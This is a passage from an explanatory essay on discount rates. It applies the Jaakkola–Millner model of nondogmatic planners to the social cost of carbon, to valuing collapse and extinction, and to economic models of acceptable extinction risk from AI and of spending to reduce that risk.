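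Two features of the calibration may exaggerate how quickly real planners would converge. First, it assumes that a planner with ρ = 0 is as likely to jump to the highest rate in the survey as to one close to her own, whereas people usually change their views gradually. Jaakkola and Millner later made planners in their climate model more likely to switch to theories close to their own, and found qualitatively similar results. Second, the calibration treats the survey answers as dogmatic views. If some respondents had already moderated their answers because they might be wrong, the calibration adjusts for that uncertainty a second time.

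## What the result implies for climate damage and for catastrophes

Carbon dioxide emitted today warms the planet for centuries, so agreement about the far future should help with climate policy. Jaakkola and Millner tested how much it helps by looking at the social cost of carbon, which is the total harm from one more ton of carbon dioxide, in today's money. A government can treat that figure as the most it should pay to avoid emitting a ton.

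### The social cost of carbon

They used a version of DICE, in which output produces emissions, emissions raise the temperature, and warming reduces later output. To keep the computation manageable, they grouped the 173 survey answers on ρ and η into ten clusters and treated the average of each cluster as one theory. They also replaced DICE's climate equations with a simple rule of about 2°C of warming per trillion tons of carbon.

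In each run, a single planner takes charge in 2015 and chooses how much the economy saves and how far it cuts emissions. She starts with one of the ten theories and may switch every ten years, most often to a theory from a large cluster. Her choices shape the whole economy, so she has to allow for what her later selves will do with it.

| Yearly switching rate | Social cost of carbon, all ten planners | Narrowest range covering 90% of survey answers |
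|---|---|---|
| 0 (dogmatic) | $3–459 | $13–459 |
| 2.5% | $27–126 | $68–126 |
| 10% | $46–96 | $76–96 |

The figures are in 2010 dollars per ton. At a switching rate of 2.5%, all ten planners would accept a policy that avoids a ton for $25 and reject one that costs $130, but they would still disagree about one that costs $50.

Much of the narrowing comes from one planner, with ρ = 0.4% and η = 0.4, whose dogmatic value is $459. Jaakkola and Millner reply that her view is not eccentric, because she represents the fourth-largest cluster. They also cite the 90% range as evidence that outliers do not drive the result, but that range drops the lowest dogmatic values and keeps hers, so it cannot show how much agreement would grow without her. The figures also depend on the units of welfare, which the model sets so that an extra dollar at the start has about the same value under every theory.

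Planners only partly agree on the social cost of carbon because it adds up damage from every year, including the early decades, when their discount rates still differ. Planners with a low ρ reach similar estimates, since most of the damage they count falls in the period they agree about. Those with a high ρ care mainly about the next few decades, so their estimates differ more.

As switching becomes more frequent, a planner's carbon cost can rise and then fall. A planner with ρ = 0.2% and η = 1.8 cares about people in the far future but gives little weight to their gains, because she expects them to be rich. When she first allows for a change of mind, the chance of a lower η raises her carbon cost sharply. With more frequent switching, she also takes on more of the other planners' impatience, which brings her carbon cost back down.

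Nondogmatism can even widen disagreement. Two dogmatic planners may arrive at the same carbon cost from different values of ρ and η, as the median philosopher and the median economist nearly do. Once they allow for switching views, their differences over η fade faster than their differences over ρ, so the two no longer cancel out. Whether nondogmatism narrows the range depends on the views in the sample, so Jaakkola and Millner needed a calibrated model to find out.

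Researchers can also handle the disagreement by publishing results at several discount rates. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) adds AI to DICE and reports results at three rates, including the philosophers' average. A government can learn from such results how much the ethics matter, but not which carbon price to use.

### Losses too large for a discount rate

In Jaakkola and Millner's model, even 6°C of warming would reduce output by only about 8.5%, so we can infer little about catastrophes from their results. Discount rates are also unsuitable for valuing very large losses. They rely on multiplying the change in consumption by marginal utility at the original level of consumption, which is accurate only for small changes because marginal utility rises as people become poorer. If consumption fell by 90%, the true loss of welfare would be 2.6 times this estimate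 when η = 1, and ten times when η = 2.

Millner's theorem covers only marginal projects, so its implications for extinction, the most extreme catastrophe, are inferences from his equations rather than claims he makes. The shared ρ̂ still applies to extinction because it discounts welfare itself, however large the change, but the growth term, η̂g, does not because it describes the value of a single extra dollar.

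Planners who share ρ̂ may still disagree about how bad extinction would be. For η of 1 or more, the standard utility function falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, which would make extinction infinitely bad. Economists usually set the utility of being dead at zero and add a constant to the utility of being alive. Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, chooses the constant to match the value that American policymakers put on a life. A year of life is then worth about six times a year's consumption. With η = 2 and today's consumption set at 1, utility is 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today and cannot exceed 7.

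A planner who thought a year of life was worth only three times a year's consumption would use the utility function 4 − 1/c. She would consider extinction today half as bad as Jones does, but she would agree with Jones about every marginal project, because adding a constant to utility does not change marginal utility. The survey answers that Millner used cover ρ and η but not this constant.

Nondogmatism reduces this disagreement for distant years, since planners give weight to each other's measures of welfare. In the earlier example of a patient and an impatient planner, both eventually put about 63% of the weight on the patient theory's measure of the loss and 37% on the impatient theory's. But extinction also takes away the near years, which each planner judges mainly by her own theory. This blend of measures also depends on the units of welfare, although the long-run discount rate does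 not.

How bad extinction is can also depend on population size. If twice as many people would otherwise have lived, extinction is twice as bad under a theory based on the sum of everyone's welfare, but no worse under one based only on average welfare.

### The cost to patient planners

A planner whose own ρ is near zero takes on a higher ρ̂ when she becomes nondogmatic. Suppose welfare stays constant for as long as humanity survives. The years beyond the next 1,000 then hold about 37% of the total weight at a ρ of 0.1%, but about 0.005% at 1%. The whole future is worth 1,000 years of present welfare at the lower rate and 100 years at the higher one.

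In the two-planner example, if the two theories agree on how good each year is, the patient planner values the whole future at 100 years of present welfare when she is dogmatic and 54 when she is nondogmatic. The impatient planner's figure rises from 25 to 36. Nondogmatism therefore narrows their disagreement over how bad extinction would be from a factor of four to a factor of 1.5.

A patient planner keeps more weight on the far future if she rarely changes her view. In the one-year version of the equation, ρ̂ exceeds her own ρ by at most roughly her switching rate. If her ρ and her switching rate are both 0.1%, ρ̂ is at most about 0.2%, and at that rate the years beyond 1,000 hold 14% of the weight. With a switching rate of 2.5%, the upper limit is 2.6%, and a rate that high would leave those years almost no weight. So unless the rival theories have discount rates nearly as low as hers,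 she can keep much weight on the very distant future only if she expects to hold the same theory for many centuries.

### Collapse and extinction

The possibility of collapse lowers the discount rate. Under Millner's formula for uncertain growth, the theory with the lowest growth term determines the consensus. The table applies this formula to two theories near opposite ends of the survey, with mean growth of 2%.

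| Volatility of yearly growth | Growth term if η = 0.2 | Growth term if η = 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.40% | 8.4% |
| 10% | 0.38% | −1.6% |

When volatility rises from 3% to 10%, the theory most averse to inequality determines the consensus rate instead of the theory least averse to it, and the rate falls by two percentage points. If ρ̂ is 2.1%, the rate would fall from 2.5% to about 0.5%.

People a century from now are almost certain to be richer than we are if volatility is 3%, but there is about a 2% chance that they will be poorer if it is 10%. If η = 4.7, an extra dollar for someone with half of today's consumption is worth 26 times as much as a dollar today, so such cases come to make up most of the average.

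Volatility of 10% is a rough stand-in for the risk of collapse and is far higher than the usual variation in a rich country's consumption. The formula also assumes that good and bad years arrive independently, so losses can build up for centuries with no tendency for consumption to recover. It applies only to projects that pay the same amount however the economy fares, so the lower rate does not apply to a project whose benefits would disappear in a collapse.

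The risk of extinction raises the discount rate, because there may be nobody left to receive the payoff. If humanity has a chance M of dying out each year, a benefit due in year t has a (1 − M)^t chance of reaching anyone, so M adds to the discount rate. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) show that ordinary deaths need not have this effect. In a stable population whose members care about their descendants, births make up for ordinary deaths but cannot make up for extinction. Nondogmatic planners who accept the same M all add the same amount to ρ̂, so they still agree.

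Growiec and Prettner see a paradox, because a society that recognises a greater danger of extinction discounts the future more and so has less reason to invest in preventing extinction. They make an exception for policies that people expect to lower the risk. This exception is large, since policies to prevent extinction are meant to do exactly that.

Whether the paradox applies to these policies depends on how they reduce the risk. With constant welfare, the future is worth about 1/(ρ̂ + M) years of present welfare. If ρ̂ and M are both 1%, the future is worth 50 years, and permanently halving M raises that to 67. If M is only 0.2%, the future is worth 83 years, and halving M raises that to 91. So a policy that halves the risk is worth more when the danger is greater. But a policy that cuts M by a fixed 0.1 percentage points adds only 2.6 years in the more dangerous world and 7.6 in the safer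 one, as the paradox would suggest. A planner who includes M in her discount rate but treats it as fixed would miss the benefit of either policy.

A government that takes its discount rate from markets can make the same mistake without noticing. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) considers what investors would do if they expected very powerful AI. They would have less reason to save if they thought it would make everyone rich or kill everyone, so either belief should raise long-term interest rates. When Chow and colleagues first made this argument, in January 2023, real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that such AI was probably not close or that markets were badly wrong. If fear of extinction did raise interest rates, a government that used those rates to evaluate safety policies would be treating the danger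 as a reason to do less about it.

### Catastrophe from AI

Economic models of AI risk often compare the benefit of faster growth with a chance of extinction, and their results usually depend much more on η than on ρ. In the simplest model in Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma*, AI raises growth to 10% a year but brings a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and society decides how long to run it. The gain and the loss are both permanent, so ρ scales them equally and cancels out. With η = 1, Jones finds that society should run the AI for 40 years and accept a 33% chance of extinction. With η = 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when the risk has reached 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, society should not run the AI at all with either value of η.

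In his second model, the risk comes all at once and ρ does matter, but a lower ρ can either reduce or increase the acceptable risk. If AI would make consumption infinite and η = 2, a planner who discounts at 2% a year, net of population growth, accepts a risk of up to 7.1%. One who discounts at 0.55% accepts only 3.1%, because she gives more weight to the future that could be lost. But if AI would also halve the death rate, the same increase in patience raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. Lower mortality makes the population grow faster for ever in this model, and a patient planner gives great weight to the extra people.

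In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) calculate the largest immediate extinction risk a planner would accept to raise annual growth from 1.75% to 30%.

| | ρ = 0.2% | ρ = 1% | ρ = 3% | ρ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| η = 1 | 88% | 69% | 45% | 34% |
| η = 1.5 | 0.08% | 0.22% | 0.28% | 0.28% |
| η = 2 | 0.0002% | 0.0007% | 0.0012% | 0.0013% |

The answer changes by a factor of two to seven along a row. Raising η from 1 to 1.5 changes it by a factor of more than 100, because at η = 1.5 utility has an upper limit and extreme wealth adds little to it.

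At η = 2, Growiec and Prettner's acceptable risks are thousands of times smaller than those in Jones's models, mainly because the models set the zero of utility differently. Growiec and Prettner set it at a subsistence level of consumption so low that it implies a year of life is worth about 47,000 times a year's consumption, compared with Jones's figure of six. Using his zero in their equation, with ρ = 3%, raises the acceptable risk from 0.0012% to 7.8%.

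A shared ρ̂ would therefore leave most of this disagreement unresolved. Planners could still differ over η, where to set the zero of utility, and how likely AI is to kill everyone, the last of which is a factual question outside the scope of discounting theory.

Nondogmatism could lead a cautious planner to accept more risk. If she holds η = 2 but may switch to η = 1, she judges future welfare partly by a measure with no upper limit. In Jones's simplest model, if she weighted the two measures equally, she would run the AI for ten years and accept a 10% risk of extinction. If AI would bring infinite consumption, any weight on η = 1 would make her accept every risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing even for someone who firmly believes in η = 1. A nondogmatic planner would reach it even if she only slightly doubted η = 2, and she would have difficulty justifying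 the exclusion of η = 1, since the median economist in the survey chose it.

Some AI policy questions need no discount rate at first. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models rules for slowing AI development and reports their risks and costs separately. In one scenario, a rule that puts safety research first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. Most planners could probably accept that trade whatever their ρ. In harder cases, they would have to put a value on the future that the rule protects.

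The value of ρ̂ matters most when a policy mainly benefits future generations. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI carries a 1% risk of extinction within ten years and that spending could remove at most half of that risk. With η = 2 and a discount rate of about 1%, he finds that society should spend 15.8% of GDP a year on prevention, even if only people now alive count. Raising the discount rate to 3% in his equation lowers the share only to 13.6%, because he takes the value of a life from government practice instead of deriving it from ρ.

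Counting as many future people as are alive today raises the share from 15.8% to 29.5%. How much to add for everyone after them depends heavily on ρ̂. If ρ̂ is 0.1%, the welfare of people living 200 years from now counts 82% as much as ours, and if it is 2%, their welfare counts less than 2% as much.
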